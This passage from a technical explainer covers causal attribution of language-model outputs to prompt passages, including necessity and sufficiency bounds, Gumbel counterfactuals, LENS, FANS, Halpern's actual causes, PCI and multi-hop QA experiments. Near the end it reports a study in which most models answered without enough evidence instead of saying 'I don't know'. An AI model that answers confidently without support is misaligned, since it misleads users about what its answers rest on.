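PN for the redundant rule is above 0 here because the calculation covers everyone with an approved loan and an account, and most of them have no guarantor. For an applicant known to have both an account and a guarantor, PN would be 0.

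Under the rule that requires both, SHAP gave the account 0.055 and the guarantor 0.855. PS and PNS also rank the guarantor higher, while PN ranks the two equally. SHAP's resemblance to PS is expected, because Watson and colleagues prove that the value function behind Shapley scores measures how sufficient a set of inputs is. An input's score is therefore the average amount by which it raises the sufficiency of a random set of the others. For two independent required inputs, SHAP always ranks them in the same order as PS, but the values can differ greatly because PS depends on how common the other input is, and the SHAP score depends mostly on how rare the input itself is. If 90% of people had an account and 90% had a guarantor, each input would have a PS of 0.9 but a SHAP score of only 0.095.

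PN, PS and PNS also don't reflect which causal path was active in a particular case. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) point this out and propose probabilistic causal impact as an alternative.

### Bounds from two measured probabilities

The probability of necessity (PN) depends on what the model would output on the same occasion with and without the passage. A tester can measure only how often "Alice" appears under each condition, but those two frequencies put bounds on PN.

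The model's random choices could be fixed in advance, in 100 equally likely sets, and each set run both with and without the passage. If "Alice" appears for 80 sets with the passage and 30 without it, these totals don't determine how many sets give "Alice" both times. The number can't be more than 30, and it can't be less than 10, because 80 and 30 add up to 110 and there are only 100 sets.

| With the passage | Without it | Least overlap | Most overlap |
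|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | "Alice" | 10 | 30 |
| "Alice" | Another answer | 70 | 50 |
| Another answer | "Alice" | 20 | 0 |
| Another answer | Another answer | 0 | 20 |
| PN | | 70/80 = 0.875 | 50/80 = 0.625 |

PN is therefore between 0.625 and 0.875. With p for the probability of the answer with the passage and q for the probability without it, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p.

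These bounds are provably the tightest possible without further assumptions. From the same counts, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is between 0.71 and 1, because 50 to 70 of the 70 sets that fail without the passage would succeed with it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is between 0.5 and 0.7.

The bounds rest on one assumption, exogeneity, which means that whatever decides whether the input is present has no other connection to the output. This holds when a tester adds and deletes the passage, but it can fail in a log of past conversations. If a search system retrieves a documentation page mostly for common questions, which the model can already answer from training, answers will be worse in the conversations without the page even if the page has no effect. Comparing conversations with and without the page would then overstate how necessary it was.

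A second assumption, monotonicity, reduces the bounds to a single number. It requires that adding the passage never prevents the answer, so the third row of the table must be 0. PN is then 0.625, or in general 1 − q/p. Epidemiologists often report this quantity as the share of cases attributable to an exposure. Without monotonicity, 1 − q/p is only a lower bound on PN, but PN must still exceed 0.5 when p is more than twice q. This supports a rule that Tian and Pearl say courts have often used, which counts an exposure as the probable cause of an illness if it more than doubles the risk. The rule can miss real causes, though. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the risk hasn't doubled, but PN could be as high as 0.625.

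Monotonicity is hard to defend for a language model because a passage that supplies the missing fact can also distract the model, or raise a doubt that makes it decline to answer. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops statistically efficient estimates of PN and PS under either monotonicity or an independence assumption, and states that either assumption may fail in practice.

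Tests of required and redundant passages often don't need to assume monotonicity. Let p be the probability of the answer with the passage and q the probability without it. When p is at least q, the distance between the bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) is the smaller of q and 1 − p, divided by p. The bounds therefore nearly determine PN when the model almost always gives the answer with the passage or almost never gives it without the passage. For example, if the answer has a probability of 0.9 with both passages and 0.05 with neither, the bounds on PN for the pair are about 0.06 apart.

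| Pair | Probability with one passage | PN of each passage | PN of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0.1 | 0.89 to 1 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Redundant | 0.85 | 0.06 to 0.17 | 0.94 to 1 |

These ranges are far enough apart to distinguish the two cases despite the sampling. The binary definitions require choosing what counts as the output and what counts as the input's absence. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) derives bounds for more than two values, which would allow for a passage that is present, deleted or contradicted.

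### Rerunning with the same random choices

If a tester could reuse the model's random choices, each pair of runs would fall into one row of the first bounds table, and the tester could calculate PN by counting. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Benz and colleagues, 2024) use the Gumbel-max trick to reuse these choices.

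A language model gives every possible next token w a number ℓ(w), its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The trick adds an independent random number U(w) to each logit and picks the token with the largest total:

next token = argmax over w of [ℓ(w) + U(w)].

If each U(w) is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, every token wins with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. A Gumbel sample can be generated as −log(−log r), with r uniform between 0 and 1. All the randomness is in U, so to find out what the model would have written without a passage, the tester deletes the passage, recomputes the logits, adds the same U and picks the winners again.

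When nobody recorded U, Ravfogel and colleagues draw plausible values for it from the Gumbel distribution, conditional on the sampler having chosen the tokens in the text, and then replay those values. The method therefore also works on text that someone generated earlier with an ordinary sampler, provided the tester has the model's logits.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They applied steering, edits to stored facts and instruction tuning to models including GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B, and compared each model's output before and after the change, using the same random numbers for both. Changes meant to be narrow had side effects, such as a gender-related edit that altered unrelated completions. If they had used new random numbers after the change, some of those differences could have been due to chance.

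The method has a property called counterfactual stability. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model picks token A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. If a changed prompt gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the model must pick A again, because A's odds have improved. With only two possible answers, this has the same effect as monotonicity. Any set of random numbers that gives "Alice" at probability 0.3 also gives it at 0.8, so PN is 0.625, the lowest value in the range.

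*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that the method always raises the probability of the token that actually occurred. In the running example, an "Alice" produced with the passage would reappear without it 37.5% of the time, although the model answers "Alice" only 30% of the time when the passage is absent. This is useful for generating text that stays close to an original, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the recovered noise to adjust that closeness when rewriting student essays. In a necessity test, however, it biases the result towards finding that the answer would have survived without the passage.

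Longer answers create another difficulty because each random number is tied to a token at a particular position. If the new answer has one extra word near the start, the later random numbers still make the original tokens more likely at their old positions, where they may no longer fit.

### Beckers's objection

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the Gumbel method assumes a mechanism that the model doesn't specify. Many mechanisms with hidden random numbers reproduce a language model's output probabilities exactly, but they imply different outcomes for what would have happened on a given occasion, as in the two columns of the bounds table. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other mechanisms are possible, but defend theirs because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice.

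Modelling a system's actual sampler would not help much. A typical sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in a fixed order, draws a pseudo-random number from that interval, and picks the token whose part contains the number. If the clock sets the seed, what the model would have said without the passage depends on when the run took place. Beckers considers such details irrelevant to what people mean by the question.

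He also shows that the Gumbel method does more than ensure stability. In an example he takes from earlier work, three answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model gives the second. A changed prompt gives them probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The Gumbel method takes the model's original answer into account and gives the first and third answers 0.35 and 0.65 under the changed prompt, even though the second answer is now impossible and seems irrelevant to how the other two compare. This happens because knowing that the model gave the second answer makes large random numbers for the other two less likely, and smaller random numbers give a greater advantage to the third answer, whose logit rose more.

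Beckers's alternative treats each token as random in itself, not as determined by a hidden number. He proves that counterfactual outputs for a changed prompt then follow the ordinary distribution for that prompt. The proof relies on every token depending on all the preceding text. Changing the prompt changes that text at every step, so nothing observed in the original run applies to the new one. The tester can therefore generate a counterfactual output by running the changed prompt, without access to the model's logits or sampler.

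For the running example this gives a PN of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which lies inside the Tian-Pearl bounds. The result is harder to accept for a passage that has no effect. If "Alice" has probability 0.5 with and without the passage, PN is 0.5 on Beckers's account and 0 with the Gumbel method. The bounds run from 0 to 1, so the frequencies are consistent with both values. Beckers's account may be right about the model, but if an irrelevant passage can have a PN of 0.5, PN is a poor sign of reliance unless the tester also reports how often rerunning the full prompt gives a different answer.

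Someone who wants outputs close to the original can add that preference explicitly. Beckers does this with a selection function, a rule that excludes some outputs before the remaining probabilities are rescaled. One such rule enforces stability by allowing only the original output and those whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the original's. Unlike Gumbel-max, this rule can give average predictions that don't match the model's probabilities. Removing the passage multiplies the probability of "Alice" by 0.375 and the combined probability of the other answers by 3.5. If the other answers are treated as a single outcome, a run that originally gave "Alice" has a 30% chance of giving it again, while a run that gave another answer must keep it. Averaged over original runs, the rule predicts "Alice" in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, although the model gives it in 30% without the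 passage.

A tester can also use shared random numbers just to make estimates of the average difference between the prompts less noisy, without assuming that they show what would have happened in any single run. The average difference stays at 0.5. For a one-token answer with two options, the variance per pair of runs falls from 0.37 to 0.25, so the tester needs about a third fewer runs for the same precision.

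### LENS and FANS: probabilities over changed inputs

Two explanation methods use probabilities of necessity and sufficiency in their scores. Both were tested on classifiers that always give the same output for the same input. The probabilities come from varying the input, so using either method on a sampled answer would also mean averaging over reruns of each input.

LENS, by Watson and colleagues, looks for small sets of inputs that are sufficient for an output. It generates many altered inputs and computes how often the output occurs when each set keeps its original values. It returns the smallest sets for which this share reaches a threshold τ, using a binomial test to account for limited samples. It then reports the share of all runs with that output that contain at least one returned set. Watson and colleagues call this measure of coverage the "probability of necessity". Pearl's PN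 corresponds in LENS to the degree to which removing the input is sufficient for losing the output.

For the prompt that needs passage A and either B or C, the answer occurs in three of the eight combinations. With τ = 1, LENS returns {A, B} and {A, C}, which together cover all three. Lowering τ to 0.75 gives {A} alone, because the answer occurs in three of the four combinations that contain A. A threshold that seems strict can therefore give a result that doesn't show that A must be combined with B or C.

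In one experiment, Watson and colleagues found a required group in real text. A small neural network trained on film reviews wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. Using LENS, they found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive result, and that replacing any one of them with "plate" made it negative. They chose "plate" because the network classified the usual placeholder for an unknown word as positive by itself. Anchors, an older method that returns a single sufficient rule, identified only two words.

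On credit and spam data, LENS's best set of each size from one to nine features was more sufficient than the same number of top SHAP features, as expected, since LENS chooses sets by their sufficiency. The comparison with Anchors is fairer. Anchors missed its own target of 0.9 in 14 of 100 credit cases, while LENS reached it in all 100. LENS checks every subset, which limits it to short lists of inputs. For the spam test, Watson and colleagues grouped each email into about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

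Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, introduce FANS, which scores a set of features by an estimate of PNS. The cause in their version is a disturbance of the set, which replaces each of its features with a neutral value with probability ½, and the effect is a change in the prediction. FANS works in two stages:

1. It selects examples similar to the input, favouring those where disturbing the set changed the prediction. It then disturbs all the other features of these examples instead, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. This share is PN.
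2. It selects similar examples where disturbing the other features left the prediction unchanged. It then disturbs the set and counts how often the prediction changes. This share is PS.

The FANS score adds PN and PS, each weighted by how often its starting condition holds. "Sufficient" here means that disturbing the set is enough to change the prediction, so a sufficient set is what we earlier called a breaking set. When FANS is applied only to the full prompt of the two-passage tables, a single redundant passage scores 0 because disturbing it never changes the output. A single conjunctive passage scores above 0, as does the redundant pair taken together.

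Chen and colleagues compared FANS with 18 other methods on three image datasets and three datasets of networks, such as papers linked by citations. FANS came first on most measures. On the citation network Citeseer, removing the features it chose changed 76% of predictions, against 52% for the next best method. These measures are roughly what FANS maximises. On the one dataset where the correct features were known, FANS recovered 58% of them in its top 12 features and came third, behind methods that recovered 62% and 60%.

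### Reruns in practice

Beckers notes that repeated runs are practical when there are few possible answers, as with yes-or-no, multiple-choice and many numerical questions. If the answer is a single token and the system provides its probabilities, one run of each prompt is enough. Otherwise the tester has to estimate the probabilities by running each prompt repeatedly and counting the answers.

The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error. The middle column applies to the drop from 0.8 to 0.3. The last column gives the largest possible margin for an interaction term, which requires testing all four combinations of two passages, with each present or absent.

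| Runs of each prompt | Drop from removing one passage | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.27 | ±0.44 |
| 100 | ±0.12 | ±0.20 |
| 400 | ±0.06 | ±0.10 |

Twenty runs are enough to see that this passage matters, but detecting an interaction term of 0.3 would take at least 100 runs of each of the four prompts, or 400 in all. If "Alice" never appears in 20 runs without the passage, its true probability could still be as high as 14%. With 60 such runs, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

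If a prompt contains 50 irrelevant passages, testing each one at the usual 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms. The tester can screen all the passages with a few runs each, then retest the most promising ones with new runs, because the largest of 50 noisy estimates is usually too large. For the same reason, the run that first drew attention to an answer shouldn't count towards that answer's probability.

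Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. Setting it to zero makes the output nearly deterministic and removes the need for many runs, but it tests a different system from the one people use. If removing a passage lowers the probability of "Alice" from 0.8 to 0.55, the model still answers "Alice" at temperature zero, while at the normal setting its failure rate rises from 20% to 45%.

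The tester must also decide in advance which outputs count as the same answer. Exact matching works for a choice between A and B, but it treats "Alice" and "Alice is taller" as different. Extracting the final answer before comparing solves this for short factual questions. For longer answers, a person or a second model can judge whether two outputs mean the same thing, but the judge's mistakes shrink the measured effect. If the judge accepts 5% of different answers and rejects 10% of matching ones, a true drop of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.425. Interaction terms shrink by the same factor if the judge's error rates are the same for every prompt. The tester can estimate both error rates by checking a sample of the judgements by hand.

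A useful report gives the counts for both prompts, the temperature and the rule for matching answers. If it also gives PN, it should separate sampling error from the distance between the bounds, because more runs reduce only the sampling error. With 80 "Alice" answers in 100 runs with the passage and 30 in 100 without it, the estimated bounds are 0.625 and 0.875, but sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.49 to 1. At the same rates, a thousand runs of each prompt would narrow it to about 0.59 to 0.92. Narrowing it beyond 0.625 to 0.875 would require an assumption about how the two sets of runs correspond, regardless of the number of runs.

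## When does removing an input misjudge its role?

In an example from Urbaniak and colleagues, the Old Boys' Club Bank lends only to men with good credit and rejects women without checking their credit. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies and is refused. The bank would also have refused her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. Neither her gender nor her credit therefore passes the but-for test, even though the bank refused her because of her gender and never checked her credit.

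### An output and its opposite

Alice's refusal is a redundant case, even though the bank's rule for granting loans is conjunctive. A loan needs two things, so the lack of either one is enough for a refusal. If x₁ is 1 for a man and x₂ is 1 for good credit, then

loan = min(x₁, x₂),
refusal = 1 − min(x₁, x₂) = max(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂).

When a man with good credit gets a loan, his sex and his credit are both necessary for the approval, but when Alice, a woman with bad credit, is refused, neither her sex nor her credit is necessary for the refusal. The result of a necessity test therefore depends on whether it is used to explain the loan or the refusal.

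The same thing happens when someone investigates a missing answer. Suppose a model can't answer whether Alice or Charlie is taller because the search system returned neither of the two passages it needs. Restoring both passages would bring the answer back, but an engineer who restores one at a time sees no improvement from either and may conclude that the search system didn't cause the failure.

Shapley values don't show this difference. When each applicant is compared with someone who differs on both facts, gender and credit each get a score of ½, both for the man's loan and for Alice's refusal.

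### Two banks that make the same decisions

Imagine a full-review bank that looks at gender and credit for every applicant and refuses anyone who fails on either.

| Applicant | Both banks' decision | Old Boys' Club Bank's reason | Full-review bank's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, good credit | Loan | Passed the credit check | Passed on both |
| Man, bad credit | Refusal | Failed the credit check | Credit |
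| Woman, good credit | Refusal | Gender, credit not checked | Gender |
| Woman, bad credit | Refusal | Gender, credit not checked | Gender and credit |

At the full-review bank, both facts count against Alice, which is simple redundancy. At the Old Boys' Club Bank, her gender leads to the refusal and also prevents the credit check that would have led to the same refusal. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the output and stops another sufficient cause from acting. The usual example in philosophy is a man whose enemies both stab and poison him. The stabbing kills him before the poison takes effect, but without the stabbing he would have died of the poison.

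A method that changes the inputs and records only the decisions gives the same results for both banks. This applies to single removal, Shapley values and the four-run interaction term, which all use only the second column of the table.

Preemption can occur in any system with a fallback. Suppose an assistant looks up a date in a company database and searches the web only if the database has no entry. If a tester deletes the entry, the assistant searches the web and finds the same date, so the entry seems unnecessary. No search took place in the original run, so the tester can check this by deleting the entry and blocking the web search too. The assistant then can't give the date. Deleting the web page while keeping the entry has no effect, whether or not the search is blocked.

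We change an input while holding an intermediate step at its original value. In Alice's case, that step is whether she failed a credit check, which she didn't, because she never had one. If we change her gender and keep "no failed check", the bank grants the loan. If we change her credit instead, the bank refuses her whether or not we hold that step fixed.

### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

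Halpern's modified definition, from his 2015 paper, makes this procedure general. In the version that Urbaniak and colleagues use, a set of facts is an actual cause of an output if it satisfies three clauses:

1. The facts and the output all actually occurred.
2. The output would not have occurred if the facts had been different in some way and certain other variables had kept their actual values.
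3. No smaller part of the set satisfies the first two clauses.

The variables that keep their values in clause 2 are called witnesses. If there are none, clause 2 is the ordinary but-for test.

To apply the definition to Alice, we have to write the bank's procedure as a series of steps:

- check = the applicant is a man
- failed check = check, and credit is bad
- loan = the applicant is a man, and there is no failed check

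Alice's gender is the only actual cause of the refusal. It satisfies clause 2 with "no failed check" as the witness, and it satisfies clause 3 because a single fact has no smaller part to test. Her credit fails clause 2 because a woman gets no loan whatever else we hold fixed. Changing both facts would get her the loan, but the pair fails clause 3 because gender is enough by itself.

At the full-review bank, Alice does fail on credit, so she is still refused when we change her gender and hold that result fixed. She gets the loan only if we change both her gender and her credit. The actual cause is the pair, and each fact is part of it.

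The test at the Old Boys' Club Bank is meant to shut off one route to the refusal and see whether the other was operating. Blocking the assistant's web search does the same. The bank test imagines a man with bad credit who hasn't failed a check. One could object that the bank's rules make such a case impossible, but I think this objection misses the test's purpose.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on which steps we write down. Suppose we leave out the failed check and write

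- check = the applicant is a man
- loan = check, and credit is good

This produces the same four decisions and still describes a bank that considers credit only for men. But now neither fact is an actual cause by itself. If Alice were a man, the bank would check her credit and refuse her, and if we hold "no check" fixed, nobody gets a loan. The actual cause is now her gender and credit together. Adding the failed check as a separate step makes gender the only cause again. Halpern's definition gives a clear answer for a given list of steps, but it doesn't determine which steps to list.

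Mothilal and colleagues apply an older version of the definition to model inputs. This version lets the other inputs take values they did not actually have, so Alice's credit is an actual cause because the decision would depend on it if she were a man. In their example, three inputs are worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. All three are actual causes under the older definition. Under the modified definition, the first input is a cause by itself and the other two are a cause only together. These causes are the minimal breaking sets, because holding other inputs at their actual values makes no difference when a model has no intermediate steps.

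### Degrees of responsibility

In Halpern's forest fire example, if the fire needs both the lightning and the arsonist's match, each is an actual cause. If either is enough, only the pair is an actual cause. Witnesses don't change either result, because the lightning and the match don't affect each other.

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed a number to go with such results, the degree of responsibility. As Urbaniak and colleagues describe it, an input's degree of responsibility is

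1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the output depended on that input. When the fire needs both causes, it already depends on the lightning, so k is 0 and the lightning's responsibility is 1. When either is enough, the match has to go before the lightning matters, so k is 1 and the lightning's responsibility is ½. The match gets the same number as the lightning in each case.

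| The output needs | Actual causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning and match | {lightning}, {match} | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Lightning or match | {lightning, match} | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| A and either B or C | {A}, {B, C} | 1, ½, ½ | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Either A or both B and C | {A, B}, {A, C} | ½, ½, ½ | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

An input has a responsibility of 1 exactly when changing it alone would stop the output, so responsibility distinguishes the cases that Shapley values score equally. It also corrects the earlier ranking, in which a vague remark that Alice is tall scored higher than five required links in a chain of comparisons. With the answer threshold at 0.5, each link has a responsibility of 1 and the remark has 0.

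In the last row of the table, passage A is enough for the answer by itself and passage B is not, but both have a responsibility of ½. This is a weakness of the measure, which shows how far an input is from being necessary but ignores how much it could contribute alone. Responsibility scores also don't sum to the output, so they aren't useful for dividing a payment.

Evidence on whether people find these numbers sensible is mixed. Urbaniak and colleagues cite 2010 experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the Chockler-Halpern account was better than competing models at predicting how participants divided responsibility. They also cite 2016 work in which Salimi and colleagues applied the measure to database queries, found some of the rankings unintuitive, and replaced it with a measure of causal effect.

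Giving Shapley values a causal basis doesn't by itself solve preemption. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) note that when rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, both are causes, even though removing either one alone leaves the grass wet. Their counterfactual Shapley values therefore also include the effects of changing several variables together, with replacement values drawn from the population.

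Suppose half of all applicants are men, half have good credit, and gender and credit are independent. Redrawing only Alice's gender or only her credit never gets her a loan, while redrawing both gets her one a quarter of the time. The method divides that quarter equally, so gender and credit each score 1/8. The scores are the same at both banks because the calculation recomputes the credit check from the new values instead of holding it fixed.

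### Probabilistic causal impact

Finding out whether some witness satisfies clause 2 can require a long search, since n intermediate steps have 2ⁿ subsets. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with random sampling in a method called probabilistic causal impact (PCI). To score one input, the tester repeats the following many times:

1. Draw the random choices in the model.
2. Draw a set of inputs to change, which must include the input being scored, and a set of intermediate steps to hold at their actual values.
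3. Draw alternative values for the inputs in the set.
4. Run the model twice with the same random choices and the same steps held, once with the inputs at their actual values and once with the alternatives.
5. Record 1 if the output occurs in the first run and fails in the second, and 0 otherwise.

The PCI score is the average of these records, multiplied by the probability that a randomly drawn set of inputs includes the one being scored. If the output is a number, the tester can instead record the distance between the actual output and the output of the run with alternatives, minus the same distance for the other run.

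In the forest fire example, suppose we are equally likely to change the lightning, the match or both, and there are no steps to hold fixed. The lightning and the match then each score 2/3 when the fire needs both and 1/3 when either is enough, so PCI distinguishes these cases too.

Unlike asking whether any witness exists, averaging can also account for how likely the circumstances are. Urbaniak and colleagues compare someone who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump with someone who drops one far away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel that then runs to the pump. Dropping the match is an actual cause of the fire in both cases, but a tester who gives unlikely circumstances little weight can assign it less responsibility in the second.

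To compare PCI with other methods, they give the bank some randomness. It now checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. It accepts 5% of men who fail the check and refuses 10% of women who pass. Half of the applicants are men and half have good credit. Alice's scores for her refusal are:

| Method | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.045 | 0.180 |
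| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Causal SHAP, with the failed check as a third input | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| PCI with no steps held | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| PCI with the failed check held in half the draws | 0.263 | 0.199 |

SHAP ranks credit first because it compares Alice with the average applicant. The bank approves 28.1% of all applicants, 9% of women and 2.3% of people with bad credit. Bad credit therefore lowers the chance of a loan more than being a woman does. The ranking reflects this pattern across all applicants, but it doesn't reflect the bank's reason for turning Alice away.

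Causal SHAP differs from SHAP when one input affects another, because when it fixes an input, it also updates the inputs that depend on it. Gender and credit don't affect each other here, so with those two inputs the scores are identical to SHAP's. Adding the failed check as a third input barely changes them, and the check itself scores only 0.007. The three-input version gives no scores for Bob, a man who failed the check, because it would need a prediction for someone who has good credit and failed the check, which the bank's rules make impossible.

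PCI also ranks credit first when the tester holds no steps fixed. Gender ranks first only when the tester holds the failed check fixed in some of the draws, so the change in ranking comes from this witness. The published PCI scores for Alice are lower than the sampling procedure would give because they count the probability that a set contains the input (2/3 here) twice. The procedure gives 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit, so gender still ranks first.

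Credit still gets a high score even though the bank usually ignored it. Urbaniak and colleagues want a preempted cause to keep some responsibility, since the bank checks one woman in five and Alice might have been one of them. That chance doesn't fully explain the score, because credit also gets 1/3 at the original bank, which never checks a woman's credit. Gender gets 1/2 there under the same settings. All of credit's score at that bank comes from draws that change gender too. If the tester changes only one input per draw, gender gets 1/4 and credit gets 0.

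A positive PCI score therefore doesn't prove that an input was an actual cause. Urbaniak and colleagues' proof covers sets of inputs, scored one set at a time. It shows that, under certain conditions, a set's score is positive exactly when the set satisfies the first two clauses of Halpern's definition. Under those conditions, the actual causes are exactly the sets with a positive score that contain no smaller set with a positive score.

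The scores also depend on how many steps the tester can hold fixed. In an example from Pearl, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another shoots his canteen, emptying it. If the traveller dies of the poison, the poisoner's PCI score is 1/3. Urbaniak and colleagues then consider a poison that kills only 10% of the time. In a case where it does kill, the poisoner's score drops to 5/24, which they present as appropriate for a less reliable cause.

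By their own account, however, the drop in the poisoner's score comes from adding "the poison was fatal" to the list of steps that the tester can hold. The calculation treats the poison as fatal throughout, so the score would also be 5/24 for a poison that kills 90% of the time.

### Tests of PCI, and what it needs

Urbaniak and colleagues tested PCI on a formula with six random inputs, whose roles they knew in advance:

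output = 5L₁ + 10L₂ + max(5O₁, 5O₂) + 5P × gate.

The gate is open (1) when L₂ is between −0.674 and 0.674, and closed (0) otherwise. L₁ and L₂ always affect the output, O₁ and O₂ can substitute for each other, and P has an effect only when the gate is open. The sixth input, D, never has an effect. The tests covered one case with the gate closed, where P should score no higher than D, and one with it open, where P should score like L₁. PCI passed all ten checks. This is good evidence that it can recognise these patterns, but the checks are lenient, because a difference in scores only had to be larger than the sampling noise.

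The paper also compares PCI with an exact search for actual causes, using a scaled-up version of a standard puzzle about people throwing stones at a bottle. Each method had an hour for each problem size. The exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while PCI reached between 73 and 145, depending on its settings. One passage reports a correct-attribution rate of 0.85 for PCI at up to 89 variables, but another reports a rate above 0.85 only up to about 60.

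Sampling works well on this puzzle because if holding a certain set of steps reveals a cause, holding any larger set reveals it too, so the tester can concentrate on small sets and miss little. In other models, a cause may show up only when the tester holds one particular set. Ten intermediate steps have 1,024 possible sets, and if each is equally likely, 1,000 draws have about a 38% chance of missing the right one. Finding such a cause by sampling can take as much computation as an exhaustive search.

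PCI can also divide responsibility between causes in cases where the but-for test can't. In a simulated epidemic with a lockdown and a mask policy, the but-for test did not separate the two policies' effects on the size of the peak, while PCI assigned the lockdown about twice as much responsibility as the masks. The lockdown scored higher in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics. Urbaniak and colleagues also ran PCI on a commercial model that estimates property values. Nobody knows the correct attributions for that model, so they treat the result as a demonstration that PCI can run at that scale.

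The most demanding requirement is a causal model, which must specify the intermediate steps and how they depend on each other. The two banks make identical decisions, so even a complete record of applicants and outcomes couldn't show whether Alice's credit played a part without knowledge of the bank's procedure. For an assistant that logs its database lookups and web searches, the log records many of these steps.

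When a language model answers from two passages in its prompt, a tester can record all of its internal calculations, but they aren't labelled "read the first passage" or "ignored the second". The tester has to work out which internal parts carried information from each passage before holding any of them fixed. Removing a part to find out what it does can also mislead, because other parts may take over its work.

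## What happens when a language model is given two passages that it needs together?

Researchers study this with multi-hop questions, whose answers combine facts from two or more passages. Three common collections are HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which use passages from Wikipedia and mark the ones that support each answer. The marked passages are those a reader with no prior knowledge would need. A language model may need fewer, because it remembers a fact from training or finds a shortcut. Removing a marked passage may then leave the model's answer unchanged, and a low attribution score for that passage may be correct.

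### Questions that need two passages and models that don't

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) give an example of each problem in *CRiT-QA*. Asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, a model answered "Mike Medavoy" without seeing any passages. Asked which county contains Mark Dismore's birthplace, and given only a passage about Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County, the model correctly answered "Hancock County", although it couldn't say where Dismore was born. It probably chose Hancock County because the question asks for a county and the passage names one.

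Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, discarded every question that the models in their study could answer from an incomplete set of its supporting passages. Of 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,417 from MuSiQue, 1,312 remained. The models had answered the other 62% without at least one passage that was supposed to be necessary. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A question with three supporting passages has seven incomplete sets, counting the empty one, and a right answer from any of them was enough to discard it.

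A question that passes this filter is a conjunctive case only if the model also answers it correctly when given all the passages. Gemma-3-27B, the main model in the study, often failed to do so. Its answers to the remaining two-hop questions in English had an average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, of 56.1 out of 100.

Meng and colleagues then translated the passages into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that a question's two passages could be in different languages. In one example, the first passage identifies Shirley Temple as the actress who played a certain film role, and the second gives the government post she held. When the first, linking passage was in a different language from the question, F1 fell by an average of 0.83 points across the models. When the second passage, which contains the answer, was in a different language, F1 fell by 8.49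 points. Both passages had passed the same filter, so two equally necessary passages can differ greatly in how much a change to their wording affects F1.

Asking a model about each step separately is an unreliable way to check whether it combined two passages. When Chinese questions came with passages in other languages, Gemma had failed to name the link when asked directly in 33% of the cases it answered correctly. For English questions the figure was 12%. Other evidence suggests that the model did not ignore the linking passage in these cases. It had failed these questions in English when that passage was missing, and the passage received at least a third of the total attribution in a token-by-token removal test. Conversely, in up to 18% of wrong answers, the model had answered both steps correctly when asked about them separately.

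### One supporting fact replaced

In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a necessity test on 39 models. For each of 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they replaced one key supporting fact with an irrelevant one. They told the models to use only the supplied text and to say "I don't know" if it wasn't enough.

| Model | Correct with all facts | Answered anyway with one replaced | Correct with all facts and abstained with one replaced |
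|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.6% | 37.2% | 49.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.5% | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 83.9% | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 86.1% | 79.1% | 16.6% |

Zhang and colleagues found that, across all their tests, 35 of the 39 models were more likely to answer without enough evidence than to abstain when they had enough. The researchers suggest that training is partly responsible, since it often rewards correct answers and treats an honest "I don't know" as a mistake.

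The second column includes wrong answers as well as right ones, so it doesn't show how often the missing fact was unnecessary. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B answered correctly with all the facts but abstained when one was replaced on 16.6% of questions. The replaced fact was clearly necessary for those correct answers. It was also necessary wherever a correct answer turned into a wrong one, so the share of questions where the fact was necessary could be between 16.6% and 86.1%. Narrowing this range requires counting the answers that stayed correct after the replacement. Zhang and colleagues found some of these in every model, usually more in the larger models of a family.

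A question may not be a conjunctive case even if the replaced fact was clearly necessary. The test replaces only one of the supporting facts, so it doesn't show whether the model needed the others.

### ContextCite and AttriBoT on HotpotQA

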